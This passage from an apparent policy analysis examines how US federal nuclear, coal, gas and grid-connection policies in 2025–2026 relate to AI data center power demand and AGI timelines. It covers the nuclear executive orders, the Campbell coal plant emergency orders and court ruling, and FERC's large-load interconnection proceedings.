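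Even with federal land and the president's backing, SB Energy would still have to pay for local support at Portsmouth. Federal ownership would also spare the company property tax on the land, but the county's draft agreement would largely offset that saving. Every data center building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years, and in return the company would pay $120 million by September 2029 and then about $5.4 million a year for each operating building. With all 17 buildings, the payments would total $1.5 billion over the life of the deal. SB Energy and OpenAI have each promised another $40 million for community projects.

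Contamination is the main drawback of these sites. Cleanup at Portsmouth will continue into the 2030s, and Forster could not establish how much of the land was ready for building. That may be one reason SB Energy plans to use farmland. At Paducah, the department expects cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

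The department presents the data centers as a way to reuse this land while the cleanup continues. It did not announce any contribution from the Paducah developers toward the $17 billion. It expects the project to bring tax revenue, 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent jobs, or about one permanent job for every $167 million invested.

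## The 2025 nuclear orders and how long reactors take to build

The data centers planned for Energy Department land will run mainly on gas, at least at first, though many people in 2025 expected nuclear power to play a larger part. On May 23, 2025, Trump signed four executive orders to speed up the licensing, testing and construction of reactors, and all four mention AI or data centers. When the department chose its first four sites two months later, *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (Nuclear News, 2025) said it was clear that nuclear power would play a significant role. By December 2026, four small test reactors had started up, but new large reactors are unlikely to produce electricity before the mid-2030s.

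### What the orders tell agencies to do

Trump gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the longest list of instructions. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) gives it at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor, and one year to decide whether an existing reactor can keep running. These deadlines pause only if the applicant fails to do its part. The order also tells the commission to cap the hourly fees it charges applicants, so it would lose income when a review takes too long.

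Trump also told the commission to reconsider its radiation limits, which assume that any dose carries some risk and that the risk is proportional to the dose. His overall goal was to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 GW in 2024 to 400 GW by 2050. The order mentions AI once, next to quantum computing, as an industry that needs a lot of energy.

Trump let experimental reactors bypass the NRC. *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (White House, 2025) counts advanced reactors as research if they are under the department's control and don't produce commercial power, so the department can approve them itself. Trump told it to approve at least three, with the goal of bringing each to criticality, the point at which its nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th birthday. The order lists data centers first among the uses for advanced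 reactors, ahead of chip factories, petrochemicals and health care.

*Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (White House, 2025) covers fuel, training and funding. It directs the Energy Department to help existing reactors add 5 GW of capacity and to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030, partly by giving nuclear projects priority for federal loans. Trump's reasons were "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence", energy independence and uninterrupted power for national security.

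### AI data centers as defense facilities

Among the 2025 nuclear orders, AI is most prominent in *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, Trump argued that AI computing at military bases and national laboratories needs power that attacks and grid failures can't interrupt. He told the Energy Secretary to start designating AI data centers located at Energy Department sites, or working with those sites, as "critical defense facilities".

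Under the Federal Power Act, a critical defense facility is one that matters to national defense and could lose power if its outside supplier failed. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary can issue orders to protect the equipment that supplies the facility. The designation could help a data center keep running in a crisis, but it doesn't pay for a power plant or make one quicker to build. The order also covers non-nuclear plants that supply a designated data center, which could include the gas plants at Paducah.

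The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), describes this as an instruction to designate the data centers, but the order directs the Secretary only to "initiate the process" and to designate data centers "where appropriate". The department's long list of its nuclear achievements, *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026), published in July 2026, includes no such designation.

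The same order sets three more concrete tasks:

- The Energy Department should aim to have an advanced reactor operating at one of its sites within 30 months, by November 23, 2027. Powering AI is one of the purposes the order gives for reactors at these sites.
- The Army must start running a reactor at a domestic base by September 30, 2028.
- The Energy Department must set aside at least 20 metric tons of high-assay low-enriched uranium for private projects on its sites that power AI and other infrastructure. Many new designs need this fuel, which is more enriched than the fuel in ordinary reactors.

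### Results by December 2026

| Target | Due | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Three test reactors critical | July 4, 2026 | Four critical by that date |
| Final NRC rules | November 23, 2026 | Several narrower rules finished by mid-November; broad overhaul still a proposal in September |
| Advanced reactor operating at an Energy Department site | November 23, 2027 | Three low-level tests completed in Idaho |
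| 5 GW from existing reactors | 2029, under a later department plan | Conditional federal loan for 1.1 GW in October 2026 |
| Ten large reactors under construction | 2030 | Conditional loans for parts and seven letters of intent in June 2026 |

The July 4 goal is the clearest success. Nuclear News called it a stretch goal in *INL hosts talk of nuclear successes, next criticalities* (2026). Antares Nuclear reached criticality on June 4, and the department announced on June 18 that Valar Atomics had too. Deployable Energy followed on June 30 and Aalo Atomics on July 4.

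At least three of the four were zero-power tests, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but produces too little heat to generate useful electricity. These tests check the physics of the reactor core, but they can't show whether the cooling system and turbine will work for years at full power or what the electricity will cost. The department expects later reactors to produce electricity from 2027 onward.

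The department also met the goal only on a generous reading of the order, which called for a pilot program "outside the National Laboratories", because three of the four reactors ran at Idaho National Laboratory. According to Michigan Public's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026), the program moved faster partly by radically cutting the rules for test reactors. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how fast a company can build a commercial reactor, which still needs an NRC license.

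The NRC has been slower. It finished its first major reactor rule under the order in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule lets companies use results from Energy and Defense Department test reactors to support a commercial application. Trump had wanted the commission to consider only risks that those departments hadn't already addressed. Under the more cautious final rule, applicants must still show that they meet every NRC requirement and explain how the commercial plant differs from the test reactor.

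The rule is also in some tension with the testing order. Trump's legal argument for keeping the NRC out of the tests was that they wouldn't demonstrate a reactor's suitability for commercial use, but companies will now use the results to help show that their reactors are suitable.

A week later the commission set schedules for contested hearings, in which opponents challenge a license. Most should now end in about a year, and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). In November the commission limited the work of its independent safety committee to new designs and other important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

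The NRC did not propose its broad overhaul of reactor regulations until September 11, as Law360 reported in *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Proposed rules had been due by February 23, according to a calendar that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, based on the order.

### Old plants: restarts and uprates

Restarting a closed plant avoids most of the construction, but it can still take years. Entergy closed the 805 MW Palisades plant in Michigan in May 2022. Holtec took it over to dismantle it but soon decided to restart it. Federal money for the restart came from a bill passed under Biden, according to *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026* (Arney, 2026).

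Holtec began loading fuel at Palisades in late August 2026 but had to stop after a fuel assembly tilted. When Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited in October, he said the plant might restart by the end of November (Carmody and Smith, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*, 2026). Holtec gave no date (EconoTimes, *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart Date Despite Wright’s Forecast*, 2026). On November 30 all the fuel was in place, but the reactor was still in cold shutdown. Holtec still had to finish testing the control and safety systems, heat the coolant to its operating temperature, reach criticality and connect the generator to the grid (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). Even if these steps go well, the restart will have taken about four years.

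The Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, may be quicker. Exelon, then its owner, closed it in 2019. Constellation, its current owner, announced in September 2024 that it would reopen the plant and sell the power to Microsoft. Constellation aims to have the plant generating electricity before the end of 2027 (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026), a little over three years after the announcement.

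Trump's officials have helped Constellation's effort to restart the Crane nuclear plant. The Energy Department completed a $1 billion loan for the project in November 2025, and in June 2026 FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The NRC finished its environmental review in September. Constellation still needed license changes then, but said the project was ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

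A third restart, at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa with Google's backing, would bring the total to about 2.25 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*. That is 3% of the 74 GW that Berkeley Lab expects US data centers to draw on average in 2030. The Energy Department expects to announce more restarts, but few closed plants are still intact enough to restart.

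Owners can also raise the output of running reactors, which the industry calls an uprate, by installing better turbines and pumps or getting permission to run the reactor hotter. In March 2026 the Department of Energy started a program with targets of 2.5 GW of uprates by 2027 and 5 GW by 2029. In October it offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion for 1.1 GW of uprates at eight plants, as Patel reported in *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan* (2026). Canary Media's *The DOE announces $5B loan to Constellation for nuclear uprates* describes uprates as far faster than building new reactors.

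Constellation also has a $4.3 billion deal with Google for 890 MW of uprates (Canary Media, *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*). The two projects may overlap, but even if they don't, they total just 2 GW. The 2027 goal looks unlikely to be met, since owners usually have to wait for a refueling shutdown to do the largest jobs, and each reactor has one only every 18 to 24 months.

### New plants: small and large

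Small reactors are supposed to be quicker to build than large ones because factories can make more of the parts. X-energy received a reactor permit in autumn 2026, which raised hopes for the industry. However, Young (2026) notes in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* that costs are still high and some projects are in trouble. If construction took four years from that permit, the plant could open around the end of 2030, but four years is an assumption because nobody has yet built a commercial small modular reactor in the United States.

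Successors to the July 4 test reactors might produce electricity sooner, but in small amounts. If each produced 10 MW, a 1 GW campus would need 100 of them.

The best US evidence on large reactors comes from Vogtle in Georgia. Its owners applied for licenses for two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors in 2008, received them in 2012 and started pouring the foundations in 2013. The reactors opened in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion. The first reactor opened 15 years after the application. Construction took ten of those years, and Trump's 18-month licensing limit would have shortened the wait by about two and a half.

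The next AP1000s should be faster to build. The design is complete, suppliers have made the parts before, and the NRC renewed the design's certification in October 2026 (POWER Magazine, *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification*, 2026). In June, the Energy Department conditionally offered $17.5 billion in loans to order slow-to-make parts, such as pressure vessels and steam turbines, for up to ten reactors. Wright and Westinghouse think early orders could save up to three years (World Nuclear News, *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain*, 2026).

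The loans would support five projects with two reactors each. Before a project can borrow, Westinghouse and its partner must each commit $500 million. Seven possible partners had signed letters of intent by June, but the department had not yet named the five projects (Industrial Info Resources, *U.S. Plans to Loan $17.5 Billion to Boost Nuclear Reactor Construction*).

If a utility applies in early 2027 and gets its license in mid-2028, its reactor would open in 2034 if construction takes six years, much faster than at Vogtle, or in 2038 at Vogtle's pace. If construction starts at the end of 2029, just in time to meet Trump's target, the reactor would open between 2035 and 2039. PricewaterhouseCoopers assumed 13 years of construction for a fleet of ten, World Nuclear News reported. Finishing a half-built plant could be quicker, and Trump's order also allows loans for that. The obvious candidate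 is V.C. Summer in South Carolina, where the owners abandoned two AP1000s in 2017.

### Nuclear power and three possible dates for AGI

The table compares these lead times with scenarios in which AGI arrives at the end of 2027, 2030 or 2035. The entries for new reactors use the construction times assumed above.

| Route | Likely first power | Ready by end of 2027 | Ready by end of 2030 | Ready by end of 2035 |
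|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | Late 2026 or 2027 | 1.6 GW if Palisades and Crane open on time | About 2.25 GW | 2.25 GW, plus any new restarts |
| Uprates | 2027 onward | Probably well under 2.5 GW | Up to 5 GW | 5 GW or more |
| Small reactors | Very small ones from 2027; larger ones around 2030 | Almost nothing | One or two plants at best | Perhaps several gigawatts |
| Large reactors | 2034 to 2039 | Nothing | Nothing | A few reactors at best |

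If AGI arrives in 2027, nuclear power will contribute little beyond the two restarts. By 2030 it might add around 7 GW, nearly all from old plants. That is less than a tenth of the power data centers are expected to draw. New reactors start to matter only if AGI arrives around 2035 or later.

### Does slow construction rule out AGI as a motive?

An official who wanted power for AGI in 2027 or 2028 would not have chosen large reactors, so it is very unlikely that Trump set the target of ten large reactors because of forecasts that AGI would arrive then. The goal of 400 GW by 2050 fits those forecasts even worse. Officials may still have expected AGI soon, and that expectation may have affected the other measures.

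Reactors that open years after AGI arrives could still be useful, because data centers will still need electricity. If AI can do most intellectual work, companies will want to run a great many copies of it, and a reactor that opens in 2035 could power them. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 might therefore want more reactors than someone who doesn't. But this reason to add power applies for decades, so it can't explain why any measure needed a particular deadline.

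The forecasts were also uncertain. An official who in 2025 saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2035 would still have given a reactor opening in 2035 a one in four chance of being ready before AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was saying at about that time that AGI might take five to ten years, so by his forecast, at least, large reactors were not absurdly late.

Restarts and uprates fit short timelines much better, and Trump gave both priority for loans. But Constellation and Holtec had decided on their restarts before he took office. Getting more power cheaply from an existing plant also makes sense without any expectation of AGI.

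The November 2027 deadline for an advanced reactor at an Energy Department site fits AGI expectations best. It applies to reactors that could power AI, and it falls within the range of dates Dario Amodei of Anthropic was predicting for powerful AI. But Trump's order gives no reason for choosing 30 months, and a single advanced reactor would supply only a small part of the power a gigawatt campus needs. The July 4 deadline was plainly chosen for the anniversary of US independence.

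Trump's stated reasons are mostly about competition and energy security. He complained that 87% of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017 use designs from two foreign countries, and he told diplomats to pursue at least 20 new agreements that would open foreign markets to US nuclear companies. NEI, the industry's trade group, also stressed competition from China and Russia in *Executive Orders Go Big on Nuclear*. AI was another reason given for the orders, but none of the reasons depends on when AGI arrives. CSIS, in *White House Executive Orders Target Ambitious Nuclear Deployment*, describes the 2030 targets as support for AI data centers and economic competitiveness. At a White House event in July 2026, Trump promoted nuclear power as a way to meet AI's surging demand for electricity (Washington Examiner, *Trump celebrates nuclear developers who hit ambitious July 4 deadline*, 2026).

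Nuclear power also had plenty of support before the AI boom reached energy policy. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to work more efficiently. That November, the Biden administration proposed building 200 GW of new nuclear capacity by mid-century, as Kaufman notes in *13 takeaways from Trump's executive orders on nuclear power*. Trump would probably have signed some kind of nuclear order without AI. AI companies brought money, since Microsoft, Google and Meta were willing to sign long contracts for power that other customers might have found too expensive.

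## Coal and gas policy justified by AI demand

New reactors can't supply much power before the mid-2030s, so the Trump administration has relied on coal and gas until then. It declared a national energy emergency, told agencies to support coal, and has kept about seven old power plants running past their closing dates. Officials often cite AI data centers as a reason, but most of the coal policy follows promises and plans that predate the AI boom. The administration also slowed wind and solar projects, which could have helped meet AI's power demand quickly.

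### The emergency and the April orders

Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (Federal Register, 2025) directs agencies to use any emergency powers they have to speed up energy leasing, production and power generation. It also directs them to use emergency procedures for wetlands permits and endangered species reviews as far as the law allows.

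Trump's order declaring a national energy emergency doesn't mention AI or data centers, although PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026) says he cited growing demand from both in it. The closest reference is a warning about the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology". In the order, Trump mostly blames Biden's policies for high prices and an unreliable grid. Its definition of energy covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, hydropower and critical minerals, but not wind, solar or batteries. In January 2026, Trump extended the emergency for another year (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy*, 2026).

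Two orders that Trump signed on April 8, 2025, mention AI. The order on the grid, published in the Federal Register as *Strengthening the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid*, opens by citing a surge in electricity demand, including from "the expansion of artificial intelligence data centers". It directs the Department of Energy to issue emergency orders faster when a grid operator expects to have to cut off some customers to prevent a complete grid failure.

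*Executive Order 14261* (Federal Register, 2025) calls coal critical to meeting electricity demand from new factories and "the construction of artificial intelligence data processing centers". One of its 12 sections is about AI, and it gave three departments 60 days to find regions where coal plants could power AI data centers. Other sections promote coal mining on federal land, coal exports and coal for steelmaking, which would not supply data centers with electricity.

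### How a section 202(c) order works

The strongest tool the administration has used for coal is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which predates both orders by decades. It works like this:

1. **Finding.** The Secretary of Energy determines that an emergency exists. Apart from war, the causes in the law include "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy", a shortage of electricity, power plants, fuel or water, and "other causes".
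2. **Order.** The Secretary tells the grid operator and the plant's owner to keep the plant available. The owner can't close it, even if the state has approved the closure.
3. **Term.** The order lasts up to 90 days, a limit that Congress added in 2015, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank that filed a brief against the department.
4. **Renewal.** When the 90 days end, the Secretary can make a new finding and issue another order.
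5. **Cost recovery.** The owner sells the plant's electricity as usual. If that doesn't cover the costs, it can ask FERC to let it collect the rest from electricity customers.

In March 2026, in its first court defense of its orders to keep plants open, the department argued that the law expressly covers rising demand and a shortage of power plants. Utility Dive reported that the department had by then issued orders for six plants with about 4.3 GW of capacity and had renewed every order that expired. By September, the orders covered about half a dozen coal plants, in Michigan, Indiana, Colorado, Florida and Washington state, and one oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania. The law firm Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) names five of the coal plants: Campbell, Schahfer, F.B. Culley, Craig and Centralia.

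The department also says it saved more than 17 GW of coal capacity from closing in 2025. The emergency orders cover only about a quarter of that. The owners of the other plants delayed closing them without an order, as CSIS had expected many to do for commercial reasons.

### The Campbell plant

The J.H. Campbell plant in West Olive, Michigan, has a capacity of about 1.4 GW. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on May 31, 2025, and replace it with gas, solar and batteries. The company and state regulators expected this to save customers $600 million through 2040, according to Canary Media's *Trump cites ‘emergency’ to keep Michigan coal plant online into winter*. MISO, the grid operator for Michigan and all or part of 14 other states, approved the closure in 2022 and found that it would cause no reliability problem.

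Eight days before the closing date, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay available. He has renewed the order six times. The seventh order runs from November 15, 2026, to February 12, 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026).

The Public Interest Organizations that challenged the orders cite an October 2025 company filing that shows the plant losing an average of $615,000 a day, or about $55 million per 90-day order. Losses had passed $135 million by February 2026 (Cook, 2026, *DOE Reups Campbell Coal Plant Emergency Ops; Losses Top $135M*). Later filings put the cost at $259 million by September, and in November the company said it had spent more than $300 million (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). According to Canary Media,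 the company's lawyer gave judges a much lower net cost of $43 million in May, which may subtract money the filings count separately.

Consumers Energy joined the court case mainly to protect its right to pass these costs on. FERC has approved a way to spread them among customers in the region, though disputes about recovery and allocation continue. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that is suing over the orders, estimates that the plants they cover have cost customers more than $600 million in total, over half of it at Campbell (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*).

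The plant generated 1.43 million megawatt-hours from January to May 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-39*. That is an average of 395 MW over those 3,624 hours, or 28% of capacity. The department considers this output proof that the region needs the plant, but other plants might have produced the same electricity.

Campbell's connection to AI is weak. In court, the government's lawyer gave four reasons for the first order: the planned closure, the difficulty of reversing it, the electricity needs of planned data centers, and a forecast by NERC, the grid reliability body, that MISO might run short of power in the summer of 2025. Judge Cornelia Pillard replied that without the NERC forecast there seemed to be no basis for an order, Utility Dive reported.

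One of the data centers planned in Michigan is the 1.4 GW Stargate campus in Saline Township, across the state from Campbell. It could use about as much power as Campbell can produce, but its builders were still working on the foundations in March 2026, ten months after the first Campbell order. The department's announcement of the seventh order discusses winter storms and doesn't mention AI or data centers.

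### The court's test for an emergency

On September 11, 2026, three judges ruled unanimously that the first Campbell order was unlawful. The opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), sets three conditions for using section 202(c):

- The department must identify a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity.
- The risk must call for immediate action.
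- The Department of Energy in particular must need to act, because the states, utilities and grid operators can't or won't.

The judges reasoned that Congress left decisions about which plants to build and close to the states, so the federal power had to be a last resort. The possibility of a shortage wasn't enough to justify using it when the department hadn't said how severe or likely the shortage would be, or when and where it might happen (Climate Litigation Database, *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*). The court wrote that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions", as quoted in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026).

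An order from May 2026 comes much closer to this test. On May 17, PJM asked the department for help because it expected a heatwave while some power plants and lines were out of service for maintenance. The next day the department let it call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites, according to Certrec's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026). PJM's request concerned a specific problem that was days away, whereas the grid operator at Campbell had approved the closure three years earlier.

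The ruling also weakens Anthropic's suggestion that the Secretary might use section 202(c) to connect AI projects, because states and utilities can foresee data center growth years ahead and are responsible for planning for it.

Campbell stayed open after the court's decision because the order it struck down had expired in August 2025, and the plant was by then running under a sixth order. On October 26, the department asked the full court to rehear the case, with the support of West Virginia and 12 other states, and it issued a seventh order while it waited. The court has since refused, Howland (2026) reported on December 8 in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*. The department can still appeal to the Supreme Court. If the ruling stands, other orders that rest on similar long-term forecasts will be hard to defend, since their opponents have sued in the same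 court.

### Why new campuses run on gas

Old coal plants mostly help the grid as a whole, while a developer who wants a gigawatt for one campus usually chooses gas. A gas plant can run day and night on site and avoids the wait for a grid connection. Two of the campuses planned for Department of Energy sites, at Portsmouth and Paducah, will rely on gas.

The difficulty with building gas plants is getting the turbines. Only a few companies make the largest ones, and Dubach reported in May 2026 that the wait had reached six years. A buyer who orders today might not receive one until late 2032. If Epoch AI's production estimate is right, US buyers might get 40 to 80 GW of turbines by about 2030, and some of those will replace old plants.

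Developers who can't wait for a large plant buy smaller machines, which arrive sooner. The 620 gas engines permitted for the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, are only about 4 MW each. Smaller machines generally burn more gas for the same electricity than a large modern plant, and they pollute the air near the campus.

Federal permits can't shorten the wait for a turbine. OpenAI and the Institute for Progress wanted data centers' orders to get priority, which would make other buyers wait longer.

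### The fuel-choice test

An official who believed that supplying power for AI by 2028 mattered more than anything else would choose power sources for their speed, whatever the fuel. They would keep useful old plants open, help developers get gas equipment, and approve any solar or wind farm that was ready to build. If the administration holds back a fast source because it dislikes the fuel, urgency about AI can't fully explain its policy.

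| Source | Time to power | Main limits | Federal policy, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plant kept open | None; it is already running | Cost, age and location | Emergency orders against closing |
| Solar with batteries | Typically one to two years of construction | Land, permits, grid connection | Slower approvals and stricter tax rules |
| Smaller gas turbines and engines | One to three years if available | Equipment, air permits, gas supply | Looser pollution rules |
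| Large gas turbines | Up to six years for delivery | Factory capacity | Faster permits and federal land |

These times leave out waits for permits and grid connections, which can add years to both solar and gas projects. A solar farm that already had its connection agreement in 2025 was therefore one of the quickest new sources of power.

The administration passes the test on coal and gas. Nothing supplies power faster than an existing plant, so keeping some coal plants open makes sense if speed is the priority, at least where data centers can use the power. But the plants under emergency orders had only about 4.3 GW of capacity in March 2026, while Berkeley Lab expects data centers to draw 52 GW more on average in 2030 than in 2024.

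The administration's justification for its coal and gas policy is inconsistent with its treatment of wind and solar. On the same day that he declared an energy emergency, Trump paused new federal approvals for wind farms. His officials later ordered work to stop on an offshore wind project and slowed permits for wind farms on land, according to e-mc2.gr's *Unpacking Trump’s Use of Emergency Powers to Prop Up Coal*. Plumer and Halper found that the officials delayed hundreds of wind and solar projects.

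The administration also made it harder for wind and solar developers to get tax credits. Developers could once qualify by spending 5% of a project's total cost, which counted as starting construction. The administration removed that option for most projects, but a federal judge restored it in June 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Judge restores 5% safe harbor rule for wind, solar*). The ruling came only weeks before July 4. Most projects that start construction after that date must finish by the end of 2027 to keep the full credit.

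Officials began to relent in November 2026, after projects had lost up to 22 months of the period when fast power would have been most useful.

### The argument for round-the-clock power

The administration replies that data centers need electricity at all hours. Wright says Americans deserve reliable power "regardless of whether the wind is blowing or the sun is shining". A Trump order of February 2026 directs the military to sign long-term contracts with coal plants. According to a memo by the House Republican Policy Committee, the order also makes it national policy that the grid should not be "reliant on intermittent energy sources".

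The argument for coal and gas has considerable merit, since grid operators can count on much more of a coal plant's capacity at peak times than of a solar farm's. Running a steady 1 GW campus on solar alone would also require at least 4 GW of panels, because solar farms in sunny places average about a quarter of their maximum output. At five acres per megawatt, that is 20,000 acres, more than six times what the Department of Energy offered at Savannah River. Even with enough batteries for every night, the campus would need backup power during a cloudy week.

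The department has some evidence for Campbell too. POWER reported that MISO issued alerts about tight conditions on at least 40 of 69 days in the summer of 2025. The department says its orders "likely saved hundreds of lives" and that the plant supplied over 650 MW, nearly half its capacity, every day during the winter storms of January 2026. To show that people would have lost power without the plant, the department would also need to estimate what MISO's other plants could have supplied.

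The need for round-the-clock power is a good reason to keep some coal and gas plants. But even if every claim about coal is right, that need doesn't justify holding up wind and solar projects that private companies want to pay for. A campus with gas engines can save fuel by using solar power during the day, and solar also helps the grid a lot in meeting demand on sunny afternoons. If cheap wind and solar power lowers the prices coal plants earn and drives them out of business, as officials could argue, the government could pay to keep some of those plants in reserve and still accept the extra electricity.

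### Promises made before AI became the reason

Trump supported coal long before he took an interest in data centers. During his 2016 campaign, he promised to end the "war on coal." When he signed the April 2025 orders, he said, "We're ending Joe Biden's war on beautiful, clean coal once and for all," MeriTalk reported.

The first Trump administration also tried to protect old plants in the name of reliability. In 2017, Energy Secretary Rick Perry asked FERC to guarantee income for coal and nuclear plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site. The commission unanimously rejected the proposal in January 2018, almost five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

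The other measures came out of the 2024 campaign. In May 2024 Trump told a rally in New Jersey that he would stop offshore wind on his first day, and in September he promised to declare a national emergency to increase the energy supply. The September promise is weaker evidence that the policy was unrelated to AI, because he had already been talking about how much electricity AI would need. But his main argument for the emergency was the cost of energy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reinvigorates America’s Beautiful Clean Coal Industry* (2025) also presents the coal order as keeping his promise to "unleash American energy".

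The study of coal-powered sites for data centers was new in 2025, and the general argument for coal was also stronger than before. When Perry made his proposal, US electricity use had been flat for about a decade, so it was hard to justify making customers pay to keep expensive plants open. By 2025 demand was growing again, and data centers were the most visible reason.

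## Connecting data centers to the grid and deciding who pays

Old coal plants and new gas plants add to the supply of electricity, but a data center can't use grid power until a utility connects it. In northern Virginia that can take seven years. Since October 2025 the Trump administration has pressed FERC to speed up these connections. FERC has told grid operators to justify or rewrite their rules, but it has not yet ruled on most of the changes the operators proposed in November 2026.

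### From application to power

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW for a campus in Ohio, where PJM runs the grid. The usual steps are these:

1. **Application.** The developer asks the local utility for 500 MW at a particular site by a particular date.
2. **Study.** Engineers model the grid on its most strained days with the campus added. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, including after another one fails.
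3. **Agreement.** The utility lists the upgrades it needs, and the two sides settle who pays for them.
4. **Construction.** The utility orders transformers and builds the substation and lines.
5. **Service.** The campus starts to draw power.

Building grid upgrades is often the slowest part of connecting a data center. The law firm Foley explains in *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* that a large data center using PJM's ordinary service would probably have to wait until every upgrade was finished. With an interruptible connection, the data center could start drawing power earlier, because the grid operator could cut it off whenever the unfinished part of the grid was under strain.

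A shortage of power plants is a separate problem. The grid operator PJM holds auctions to pay plants to be available in a future year. Its auction for 2027–28 fell 6.6 GW short of what it needs for reliability, according to a FERC order (2026). A data center developer could build its own plant, but that plant would normally join a separate queue, and most operators' rules take little account of the data center it would serve next door.

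### The Energy Secretary's request

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that FERC take jurisdiction over connecting loads above 20 MW directly to the transmission system. He used the same legal authority that Rick Perry had used as energy secretary in 2017. Under that authority, FERC had to consider the proposal but didn't have to adopt it.

Wright wanted standard deposits and penalties for developers who withdraw, joint applications for a data center and its power plant, and faster studies for data centers that agree to cut their power use when told to. Large loads would pay 100% of the cost of grid upgrades. He asked FERC to finish by April 30, 2026.

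His reasons were that manufacturing and "American AI innovation" would both need "unprecedented and extraordinary quantities of electricity", as he wrote in a letter that Foley quotes in *DOE Proposes New Federal Standards for Interconnecting Large Loads to the Grid*. The department's announcement, *Secretary Wright Acts to Unleash American Industry and Innovation* (2025), adds that the rule would position the United States to lead in AI. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or link the April deadline to any forecast of AI capabilities.

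State officials objected that this was a state matter. All 19 state utility commissions that filed comments were worried about their authority over retail service, according to NARUC's *Reply Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners*. The association of state consumer advocates, NASUCA (2025), wrote that FERC had never regulated load. Pennsylvania's utility commission (Pennsylvania PUC, 2025) argued that connecting a customer is local distribution, which federal law leaves to the states, and cited FERC's own Order 888, the 1996 rule that opened access to the transmission system.

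Wright conceded that FERC had not used such authority before. But he argued that customers who connect directly to the interstate transmission system are using something FERC already regulates, and he limited his proposal to them. Nick Guidi, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, told Utility Dive that the proposal "could very well be valid" and that the question had never been settled.

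The practical objection was stronger. The power company Talen Energy warned FERC that if states sued, developers might wait years to learn which rules applied. Meta stood to gain from faster connections but feared that a detailed national rule would slow down utilities that already connect data centers well. It preferred guidance and, where appropriate, minimum standards. OpenAI, by contrast, had asked for standard federal rules.

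### The orders of June 18, 2026

FERC let Wright's deadline pass and then took a legally safer route than claiming authority over connections. It used section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets it investigate whether existing transmission rules are "just and reasonable". It preliminarily found that the rules of all six regional grid operators it regulates did not meet this standard, because they lacked clear terms for large loads. The operators had 60 days to defend their rules or propose changes, and could ask for a pause of up to 90 days.

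The orders changed no rules by themselves, as another Foley guide, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026), points out. The law firm Sidley describes the reforms that FERC wanted the operators to consider in *FERC Launches Region-Specific Reform Initiative for Large-Load Interconnection and Co-Location* (2026):

| Subject | Possible reform | Effect on a data center |
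|---|---|---|
| Applications | A standard definition of a large load (FERC suggested 50 MW or more), with set fees and study steps | A clearer process, and perhaps fewer upgrades if it can cut its use |
| Costs | Agreements to pay a minimum amount even if the expected demand never appears | More financial risk for the developer and less for other customers |
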